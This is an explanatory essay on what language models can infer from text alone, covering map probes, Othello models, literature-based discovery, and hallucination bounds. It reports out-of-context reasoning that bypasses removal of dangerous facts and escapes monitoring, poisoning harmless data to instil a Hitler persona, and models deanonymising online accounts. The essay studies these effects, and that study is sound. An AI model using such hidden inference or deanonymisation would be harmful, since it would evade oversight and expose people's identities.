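| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Word statistics therefore account for much of the original result. The vectors for eastern places, for instance, are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those for western places are closer to the names of American universities. The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large, so the language model contains something they lack.

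Most of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the places in the right country would score 0.96 or higher. Within countries, Llama 2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the true ones. The model also usually put historical figures in roughly the right century but could hardly order them within it.

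A stricter test leaves a region out of the probe's training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, the probes did worse but still much better than chance. They tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average. This counts against a complete map that a simple probe can read off as latitude and longitude. It doesn't rule out a map in other coordinates, because a probe trained without Africa has to extrapolate how the model's coordinates continue there.

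Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether Llama 2 uses its representations of time. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They then had the model complete sentences stating that a certain work "was written in 19" while they held the neuron's activity at different values. In every example they tried, this was enough to change the model's prediction. The experiment is evidence that the model uses some of its information about dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses a map.

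The training text very probably stated many of the answers. The world places all have Wikipedia articles, which usually give coordinates, and biographies give dates of death. So the probes mostly show how the model organises facts it has read, and they are weak evidence that it could infer a city's position if no text gave it. Inferring a city's position from its distances to other cities is a better test.

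The astronomers would also have trouble training such a probe, because it needs thousands of places whose coordinates are already known. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, describe a method that needs only a few examples. They took the vectors that commercial models produce for American presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. The difference between the vectors of a few early speeches and a few late ones gave them a direction for time, and they ranked all the speeches along it. The ranking was fairly accurate, but speeches mention current events and sometimes dates, so ordering them requires little inference. Still, if a few Alienese annals had dates, the astronomers could use the same method to put undated ones in approximate order.

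### Asking about land and water

A simpler way to get a map out of a model is to ask it about one point at a time. In *How does a blind model see the earth*, a 2025 LessWrong post, the writer henry asked dozens of models whether a given latitude and longitude was over land or water. The probability of "Land" at each point set the brightness of one pixel.

Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are. Larger models produced recognisable continents, and the text-only Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, produced some of the sharpest. Some of the other models tested, such as Grok, had also trained on images.

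Readers objected that the training text must have contained long tables of coordinates. henry replied that a model that had only memorised cities should produce spikes of land around them, not smooth blobs. The text did state many of the coordinates, but the blobs suggest that the models also fill in the gaps between them. As a reader noted, if two points on the same latitude are on land, a point halfway between them probably is too.

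This works only because geography is regular. Another reader asked GPT-5 about an address from what3words, a system that labels every small square on Earth with three unrelated words. Even after searching the web, GPT-5 concluded that the address was probably in the sea, when it was in Westminster. Neighbouring squares have unrelated labels, so each label is an arbitrary fact.

### Colours, sounds and movement

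Text-only models can learn that bananas are typically yellow. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether such models also learn how colours relate to one another. They compared the vectors that several small text-only models assigned to colour words with a standard measure of how similar the colours look to people. The two matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

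Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then tried something close to what Michael's octopus does on land. They gave GPT-3 the numerical codes of some colours with their names, and prompted it to name others. The largest version could often name colours in parts of the spectrum that the examples didn't cover. To check that it wasn't just reproducing codes from the web, they also shifted all the colours systematically, so that the usual pairs of codes and names no longer applied. It did much better on this than when names were assigned at random, which suggests that it had learned something about how the colours are arranged.

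Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the comparison to other senses in 2023. They asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli described in text, for example as colour codes or frequencies in hertz. The ratings correlated with people's for all six kinds of stimuli, including pitch, loudness and taste, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' ratings. GPT-4 had also trained on images but was not consistently better at colours. However, many textbooks describe the colour wheel and explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, so the models' training text probably contained some of the answers.

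In the most extensive comparison, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) had models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that thousands of people had used. Some scales measured non-sensory qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through senses such as sight or smell, or by acting with their hands or feet. Models without visual training, such as GPT-3.5, agreed with people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones and least on those about movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, agreed better with people on scales related to vision.

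Leakage could not easily explain this pattern, because memorising the human ratings, which were already public, should have improved the models' results on all the scales. The comparison between models is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than exposure to images. The simplest explanation of the decline is that people write more about whether they like a thing than about which muscles they use to pick it up. Alienese manuals for surgeons or dancers might partly fill that gap.

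Probes for inner experience need the same caution as probes for places. Barenholtz re-examined a claim that 25 language models represent pain. The claim rested on how well probes could separate sentences about painful situations from sentences about fear, sadness and other things. The language models scored from 0.91 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but averages of static word vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Most of the separation could therefore come from words about injury, although the language models did better, especially at telling pain from intense pleasure.

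### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth also learn about colours and much else mainly from language. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what 20 of them knew about how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They largely agreed with sighted people on every dimension except colour.

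Sighted people found colour the easiest dimension to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a bat is a mammal that flies, you can guess that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird.

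Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that language could teach blind people about the animals' appearance through patterns in word use, even if nobody described the animals to them. They found that similarities between word vectors for the animals predicted some of people's judgements of their appearance. Kim and colleagues answered that inference is still key, for people as well as for word vectors.

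The two explanations may be hard to separate, because word vectors also reflect what kind of animal something is. "Bat" occurs in similar contexts to the names of other small mammals, and a learner can infer from this that bats have fur. The distinction matters less to the astronomers than the result. A corpus that never describes an Alienese animal could still show that the animal belongs with others whose appearance is known.

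A later study by Bedny's group found a limit to this kind of learning. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely than two cars to share a colour, and gave similar explanations. Language had taught blind people how colour works better than it had taught them the colours of particular things, which are less regular and often close to arbitrary.

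Blind people are only a partial guide to what text alone can teach. Unlike a text-only model, they can feel a cat's fur, hear where a bird is, and ask questions. But the model has read far more than any person.

### Keeping track of a story

The facts so far have been permanent. To follow a story, a reader also has to track a situation that changes, including changes the text doesn't mention. For example, if a character takes a key out of a chest that held nothing else, the chest is now empty.

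Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BART and T5, two small text-only models, represent changes in the things a text describes. In one experiment, the text listed the contents of several beakers, then gave instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. A probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the model's internal numbers for the words that had introduced that beaker. For T5, the probe got 75.5 per cent of the beakers right, compared with 64.9 per cent for a probe of an untrained network and 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3 per cent of examples.

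The second experiment used a text adventure game with doors, keys and containers. The probe recovered the complete situation in 53.8 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for an untrained network. The text sometimes nearly stated the answer, since "You close the chest" contains most of the fact that the chest is closed. But only about half of the actions shared any words with the facts the probe had to find.

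Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information:

1. They wrote two versions of a text about the same beakers. The first version ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second by emptying the second.
2. They took the model's internal numbers for the first version, but replaced those for the second beaker with the numbers from the other version.
3. The result corresponded to no text that anybody had written, but it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty.
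4. They let the model continue, and checked whether it avoided instructions that would use liquid from either.

T5's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unaltered versions. The model was evidently using the numbers the researchers had swapped. However, these situations involve only a few objects, and the probes still made many mistakes.

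### The robot's position and the board

A model tested on natural stories may have already read relevant text elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this by training a model from scratch on an artificial corpus. MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* describes such an experiment, by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard in 2024. They trained a language model on more than a million random puzzles about a robot on a grid, along with programs that solve them. The text gave the grid at the start and the end but never the robot's position in between. As training went on, a probe could read the robot's changing position from the model with increasing accuracy, and by the end 92.4 per cent of the programs the model wrote were correct.

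Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had stored only the instructions and the probe had learned to follow them. They trained a new probe to find where the robot would be if the instructions had different meanings, such as "up" meaning "down". A probe that followed the instructions itself should learn the false meanings as easily as the true ones. The new probe did noticeably worse, so the model's numbers contained something about what the instructions really do. Rinard acknowledges that the experiments weren't designed to show whether the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

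The best-known test of both questions uses Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and turn them over to their own colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on 20 million randomly generated games, each written only as a list of the squares where the players put discs. The model saw no other text, and the lists contained no mention of a board, the colours or the rule for turning discs over.

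The trained model suggested an illegal move only about 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, a newly trained model still made very few errors in such games, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. A probe could read the state of the board from the trained model with 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network.

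That probe was itself a small neural network. A simple weighted sum, used to identify black and white discs, got about 20 per cent of the squares wrong. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which changes every turn. A weighted sum used to identify that distinction could read nearly the whole board. A probe may therefore fail because it tests for the wrong quantity, which would be a serious risk with a model trained on texts about an unfamiliar world.

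Li's group also changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that a particular disc had been flipped. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board. Before the intervention, they differed from those moves on an average of 2.68 squares, and afterwards on 0.12. The difference was just as small for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The model therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

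Othello is an unusually favourable case, since every list of moves determines the board exactly and the corpus contained millions of error-free games. The kind of game in the corpus also matters. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether such models treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same position. A model trained on random games generally did, but one trained on championship games generally did not, even though most of its moves were legal. Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games omit much of what the rules allow. The astronomers might therefore learn more about the rules of an Alienese game from beginners' games than from champions' games.

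## Inferring facts that no text states

The Othello model could work out the board from a single list of moves. In a real corpus, the evidence for a hidden fact is usually more scattered. Half of it may be in a medical journal and half in a study of diet, or several hundred receipts may each contain a little of it.

### Joining two medical literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after reading other people's articles. In this condition, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for biomedical searches, retraces the steps:

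1. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. He then searched for articles on these properties of blood, leaving out any with Raynaud's in the title.
3. Some of them reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

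In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on blood and Raynaud's. Together the articles implied a link between fish oil and Raynaud's, but no citations connected the two groups. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson analysed the titles by hand. Software for such searches came later.

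Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern, in which one literature reports that A affects B, another reports that B affects C, and nobody has put the two together. They expect many such gaps, because science keeps dividing into specialities and the possible connections grow faster than the literature. For example, doubling the number of specialities from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to about two million.

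They also warn that such a chain proves nothing. Thick blood might be a harmless side effect of Raynaud's, in which case thinning it wouldn't help. A chain can even conflict with clinical evidence. There was clinical evidence that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it could make patients' thinking worse.

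DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah soon tested fish oil in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands in water. After six weeks, the patients taking fish oil typically lasted 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 at the start. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

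Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for the method. It does provide modest support, but the trial was small and the differences were only just statistically significant. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, could find only one other study of patients, which reported no significant effect in people who had Raynaud's as part of another disease. Swanson's later suggestion that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine attracted more interest. By 1996, more than a dozen research groups had reported either a deficiency in migraine patients or a benefit from supplements.

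The harder problem is choosing among possible connections. Wren had a computer link every pair of drugs, diseases, genes and other terms that occurred together in any of 12.9 million medical records. Because a few terms, such as "blood", occur with almost everything, nearly any two terms have something in common. Wren then ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a measure based on mutual information. A program that tested its suggestions in order would have run over a thousand other trials before reaching fish oil. Swanson had the advantage of understanding why thick blood might matter.

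In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues got more useful rankings by asking a narrower question. They trained word vectors on 3.3 million abstracts, mainly from materials science, and looked for materials that could turn heat into electricity. Some materials had vectors close to the vector for "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned them alongside that word. These materials had appeared near terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear near known thermoelectrics.

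Tshitoyan's group tested the method by training it only on abstracts from before a certain year and checking its predictions against later ones, repeating this for a series of years from 2001 onwards. On average, researchers were eight times as likely to study the thermoelectric properties of a top-50 prediction within five years as those of a random material that nobody had yet tried. The method would have predicted one of the best thermoelectrics, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, from abstracts published four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

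This test partly measures what scientists choose to study, and they may have been following the same clues. But it needs no laboratory, so the astronomers could use it too. They could make predictions from older Alienese texts and check them against newer ones, if they knew which texts were older.

### Finding lost cities in merchants' records

Many records may also each give a little evidence about a quantity that none of them states. About 3,900 years ago, Assyrian merchants kept accounts on clay tablets at Kanesh, in what is now central Turkey. One typical tablet records 6.5 shekels of tin spent on the way to Timelkiya and the hire of a donkey from there to Hurama. The merchants had no reason to say where these cities were, and archaeologists still haven't located some of them.

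Barjamovic, Chaney and colleagues (2019), in *Trade, Merchants, and the Lost Cities of the Bronze Age*, estimated the positions of ten lost cities by counting trips between cities. They searched about 12,000 texts by computer and found 2,806 tablets that named at least two cities. They read all of these and kept the 198 that described actual journeys, which gave them 391 trips among 25 cities, 15 of which had known locations.

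Their method relies on the fact that places trade less the farther apart they are. If s is the share of the shipments reaching city j that come from city i, its expected value is

s = αᵢ dᵢⱼ^(−ζ) / Σ αₖ dₖⱼ^(−ζ).

Here d is the distance between two cities, α measures how much a city tends to export, and ζ (zeta) determines how quickly trade falls with distance. The sum covers every city k that could have sent goods to j. Economists call this a gravity equation because it resembles Newton's law of gravitation.

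Barjamovic and colleagues first estimated ζ from trade between the known cities and got 1.9, close to the figure for goods that leave modern Turkish cities by road. At that value, doubling the distance divides trade by 2^1.9, or about 3.7. They then used a computer to search for the export tendencies and the ten missing positions that brought the predicted shares closest to the recorded ones.

Suppose a city 200 kilometres from Kanesh sent 6 shipments there, and a lost city with the same α sent 22. That is about 3.7 times as many, so the lost city should lie on a circle around Kanesh with a radius of about 100 kilometres. A circle around a second market would cross the first at two points, and a circle around a third market would identify the right one. In practice the lost city's α is also unknown, so the method needs data from at least one more market. Markets with no recorded shipments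 from the city also help, since the lack of shipments suggests that the city was far from them.

Two historians, Massimo Forlanini and Gojko Barjamovic, had already proposed sites after studying routes, landscapes and surviving place names. Barjamovic is also an author of the trade study, but the calculation did not use either historian's proposals. This table compares them with some of the estimates:

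| Lost city | Uncertainty of the estimate | Distance from Forlanini's site | Distance from Barjamovic's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washaniya | 35 km | 68 km | 13 km |
| Shinahuttum | 34 km | 24 km | 24 km |
| Durhumit | 49 km | 220 km | 48 km |
| Tuhpiya | 38 km | 128 km | 112 km |
| Purushhaddum | 154 km | 168 km | 193 km |
| Shuppiluliya | 89,914 km | 89 km | 85 km |

The uncertainty for Shuppiluliya is more than twice the Earth's circumference, which means the tablets hardly constrain its position. The estimate for Tuhpiya is more worrying because it looks precise but is far from both historians' sites, though it is near a site that another scholar proposed in 1963.

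As a stricter check, Barjamovic and colleagues treated each of the 15 known cities in turn as lost and estimated its position. For nine cities near the centre of the network, the average error was 40 kilometres. The estimate for Hattush, later the Hittite capital, was 3 kilometres from the city's true position. The estimates for cities at the edge were less precise, probably because all their trading partners lay in roughly the same direction.

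The merchants' routes provided another check, since a caravan wouldn't normally go far out of its way between two stops. Every estimate except Purushhaddum's was compatible with the recorded routes. This supports the estimates only weakly, because the limits on detours had to be very loose and many of the trips used to calculate the estimates came from the same routes.

The equation also uses only the trips recorded in the tablets. It put the city of Hahhum in high, snowy mountains, although historical sources place it on the Euphrates. Anyone using the method on Alienese trade records would do better to combine it with any information in the texts about rivers and passes.

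Excavation could settle where some of the cities were. The most likely site for Washaniya is a mound called Yassıhöyük, where archaeologists have found remains from the right period. Another mound close to the estimate would be harder to excavate because it has a mosque and a high school on top. The astronomers can't dig, but they could test how far to trust the method by withholding the locations of known cities and comparing its estimates with them.

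### A model that names an unnamed city

Barjamovic and colleagues chose the equation and told the computer what to look for. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a city's identity without being asked to. They ran the test because a developer might remove a dangerous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, from a model's training text but leave hints in many harmless documents. If the model could combine the hints, removing the fact would not be enough.

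Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random labels such as "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 short questions and answers about the labelled cities. A typical answer gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, and others gave compass directions. The cities named in the questions were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled ones, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres so that the model couldn't simply match distances it had memorised.

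The training examples did not include the meaning of any label. But when the researchers asked for the name of the city, the model was right 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use the city's identity to answer a related question. When asked to choose a common food in the city from five options, with the other four from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent.

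The answer could not have come from leakage, because the labels were new and random. But the model had already learned where Paris is, and it was given a general instruction that the labels stood for real cities. Its task was to identify a known place from its distances, whereas the Assyrian study had to find positions that nobody knew.

The model's prior could also override the evidence. In early trials where the hidden city was Ankara, the model mistook it for Istanbul even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, famous cities in the main experiment. The model would probably do much worse with an ordinary town. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the same five cities.

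Other tasks gave mixed results. After training on pairs of numbers such as 5 and 19, GPT-3.5 could often write out a simple rule like x + 14, but it struggled with more complicated ones. In another task, each training example showed the result of one toss of a biased coin. For half the models, the coin landed on one side 70 per cent of the time, and for the other half, 80 per cent. When asked to choose between the two figures, all the models preferred 80, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred it more strongly, so the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had learned from. Distinguishing the coins with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate examples.

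When GPT-3.5 only read the distance records in its prompt, up to 200 of them, and could not reason in writing, it named the city no better than chance. The inference apparently happened during training, where nobody could read it. Treutlein and colleagues note that this makes such knowledge hard to monitor, but they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would be dangerous.

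In 2025, Atticus Wang and colleagues offered a simple explanation for many results of this kind. They found that the further training mostly adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has. This explanation fits the confusion of Ankara with Istanbul. It also suggests that a model trained on Alienese could more easily recognise a city it had often read about than infer a new one.

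Later that year, Jan Betley and colleagues gave an example closer to the original worry. They trained a model on 90 harmless answers to personal questions, such as "Wagner" when asked about its favourite music. Each answer was true of Hitler, but none could identify him on its own. The model began to answer as Hitler on other subjects. A filter that checked each document separately would have found nothing to remove.

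### What a text reveals about its writer

Writers also reveal facts about themselves through their word choices. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used this to study the *Federalist Papers*, a series of political essays from the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had each claimed to have written the same twelve essays. In their other writings, Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per thousand words and Madison only about 0.2 times.

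Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words doesn't contain "upon". Hamilton would be expected to use it 6 times and Madison 0.4 times. If each use is independent of the others, the probabilities of never using it are

Hamilton: e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025
Madison: e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

The word's absence therefore favours Madison by about 270 to 1. Uses of a word in real writing aren't quite independent, which weakens the evidence, but Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence from many such words and concluded that Madison had probably written all twelve.

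What people write about can be just as revealing. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer things like age, income and home town from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at a junction that people associate with Melbourne.

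The researchers had no independent record of who the users were, so they compared the models' answers with those that human readers had inferred from the users' Reddit activity. They counted only the answers those readers were fairly sure of. The 85 per cent is therefore the accuracy for facts that a careful human reader could also infer. It doesn't measure how often a typical comment reveals where its writer lives.

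More recent models can sometimes identify the actual person. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could match anonymous online accounts to real identities or to other accounts by the same person. In the best case, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches, and nine out of ten of their answers were correct. The best older method found almost none. The right answers in these tests don't depend on a human reader's guess, so the tests are stronger evidence than the Reddit study.

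All of these methods need some texts whose writers are known. Mosteller and Wallace needed essays known to be Hamilton's, and GPT-4 had to be trained on text stating that hook turns are common in Melbourne. If some Alienese letters name the sender's province, the astronomers could learn which words and customs go with each province, then use them to infer where the unsigned letters came from. Without any such letters, they could still group texts that seemed to come from the same writer or region, but they wouldn't know which writer or region it was.

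### Estimating how much the corpus leaves out

The learner can't infer an arbitrary fact that leaves no trace in the corpus, but it can estimate how many of the facts in any further texts would be new to it. It can do this with the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Suppose the Alienese corpus mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these mentions give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus. If we set aside one of the 10,000 mentions at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its birthday doesn't appear in the other 9,999. A new mention from the same source would be in almost the same position, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that it would give a birthday the corpus doesn't contain.

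We can see why this works from the probabilities. If each mention has probability p of giving a particular birthday, the chance that this birthday appears exactly once in N mentions is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N and adding up over all birthdays gives

expected share of mentions seen once = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1).

For the next mention to be new, it must give a birthday that none of the first N gave, so

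expected probability of something new = Σ p(1 − p)^N.

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is nearly 1 for anything rare. Birthdays that are mentioned often, such as a queen's, add almost nothing to either sum.

The 20 per cent applies to mentions, not people, so the corpus could omit 99 per cent of all birthdays if writers rarely mention them. The estimate also doesn't cover facts that writers never record, so it can't correct for reporting bias.

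Copying can make the estimate useless. If scribes made a second copy of every document and both copies survived, nothing would appear only once, and the estimate would be zero however much was missing. The astronomers would have to remove the duplicates first.

### Why a good imitator makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala used the Good–Turing estimate to show that a model which imitates its corpus well will make false statements. Any model that gives every possible sentence some probability will sometimes produce a false one, so the interesting question is how often it does so.

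Suppose a model writes new sentences about Alienese birthdays. To match the real texts, about 20 per cent of its sentences should give birthdays that aren't in the corpus. But the model can't infer these birthdays from the corpus. If the Alienese year has 365 days and the model picks a date at random for each person, only about one in 365 of these sentences will be true. Nearly 20 per cent of its birthday sentences will therefore be false, even though the corpus contains no errors.

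The exact result depends on the model's calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over statements that it considers about equally likely. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the bound in this form:

false statements ≥ share seen once − calibration error − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

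The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When false statements vastly outnumber true ones, m is large and the third term on the right is negligible. In our example, N is 10,000 and the share seen once is 0.2. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the last term is about 0.054. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 14.6 per cent of its statements are false. With a million mentions and the same share seen once, the minimum rises to about 19.5 per cent.

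A model can avoid this by repeating only birthdays it has read. It would then make no false statements, but its calibration error would be about 0.2, because it would never write the new birthdays that make up a fifth of real mentions. The bound would fall to zero or below, so it would no longer imply that the model must make false statements.

Kalai and colleagues explain why training on text alone tends not to produce such a model. If a model is badly calibrated in a simple way, raising or lowering all its higher probabilities together will improve its predictions of the text. Training a model to predict text tends to make this adjustment. But they stress that false statements are inevitable only at this stage. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", though it will then imitate text less well. The astronomers might therefore want one program to write plausible Alienese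 and another to answer questions about the planet.

The proof also makes the strong assumptions that each document contains one statement, that every statement in the corpus is true, and that all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be true. The last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that follow a pattern. Given the distances in the training text, "City 50337 is in France" is much more likely to be true than "City 50337 is in Peru", although the text contains neither sentence.

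### True statements among the unseen ones

Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced that last assumption to study scientific discovery. They divide the statements missing from the corpus into a small group of plausible candidates and a vast number of others that are almost all false. The corpus makes each candidate fairly likely without settling whether it is true. Say that its probability of being true lies between a and b. When a model proposes candidates, the expected number of true ones for each false one must then lie between

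a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the model will produce, on average, between one and four false candidates for every discovery.

The share of facts seen once also sets a lower and an upper bound on how many discoveries the model makes. Suppose that the share is again 20 per cent, the model is well calibrated, and half of its new statements are plausible candidates. If we ignore the small corrections, discoveries should make up between 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2) and 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2) of what it writes. Facts seen only once are therefore a sign both that there is still something to discover and that the model will make things up.

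The researchers tested this on new materials. They further trained two models, each with between 12 and 21 billion parameters, on known compounds. Then they gave the models a compound's elements, properties and atomic arrangement, and asked for its exact formula. The correct formulas first appeared in a database in 2025, after the cutoff for both models' original training text. The models got more formulas right when more of the training examples used a combination of elements found in no other example. The same was true when the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given activity.

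To check whether the effect arose simply because these training sets covered more combinations of elements, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of combinations the same and varied only how many appeared once, and the effect remained. It disappeared when they trained the models on the same examples three or five times, by which point the models had become less well calibrated, as the theory would predict. More combinations seen once also led to more false answers on new compounds from the same database as the training examples.

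These experiments don't test the theorem directly. The theorem is about the number of statements that appear once, but the experiments counted combinations of elements, which several compounds can share. The models also had to reproduce the recorded formula exactly, so a different compound that would have worked equally well counted as a mistake.

The astronomers would struggle to use the bounds on discovery, because these depend on a and b, which Uzunoglu and colleagues say are hard to estimate in practice, even on Earth. Knowledge from home might help only a little. Training on DNA alone did not prepare a model to predict materials, though adding varied DNA examples to the materials data seemed to improve its predictions slightly. If that holds more generally, a model would need examples of Alienese chemistry before its training in other sciences helped much in predicting new Alienese compounds.

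## Whether a learner could find laws that the writers did not know

Those new compounds followed chemistry that was already known. In the last of the six steps, the learner must find a law that holds throughout the source world but that none of its writers had found. In one respect this should be easier than finding a stranger's birthday, because a law leaves traces wherever people write about the things it governs. For example, sailors who have never heard of gravitation still record the tides in their logs.

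### Relativity from the books of 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this ability at a summit in New Delhi. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911, then checking whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis offered this "Einstein test" as a way to identify artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

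The learner in this test has only the writings of people who didn't know the law, just as a reader of the Alienese corpus would. We know the law, so we can check the learner's answer.

But the astronomers would already know general relativity, and gravity presumably works the same way on both planets, so they wouldn't need to infer it from Alienese texts. The test is more informative about a program trained on Alienese alone, or about laws that neither civilisation has found, such as how some alien disease passes from parents to children. The testers also speak the language of the corpus and know which puzzles turned out to matter. If they ask the model about Mercury's orbit, they have already picked out an important puzzle for it.

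The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that a small enough observer can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A complete library from the end of 1911 contains both papers. A model with nothing later than 1900 would have to discover special relativity and then the 1907 idea for itself.

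### Models that stop at a date

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt with Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900. 张 (2026) describes the attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese news report on such models. Hla prompted the model with experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but didn't connect the findings.

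The near miss is hard to weigh as evidence, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles and the model could have read something similar. The result from the lift prompt is more informative, because that prompt contained the idea Einstein started from and the model still didn't get to the theory.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 patent for xerography.

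Researchers have tested this with computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They showed a model trained on text from before 1931 a few short Python programs and asked it for new ones. All its correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, given a program that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. The step is small, but no text from before 1931 could have contained the answer.

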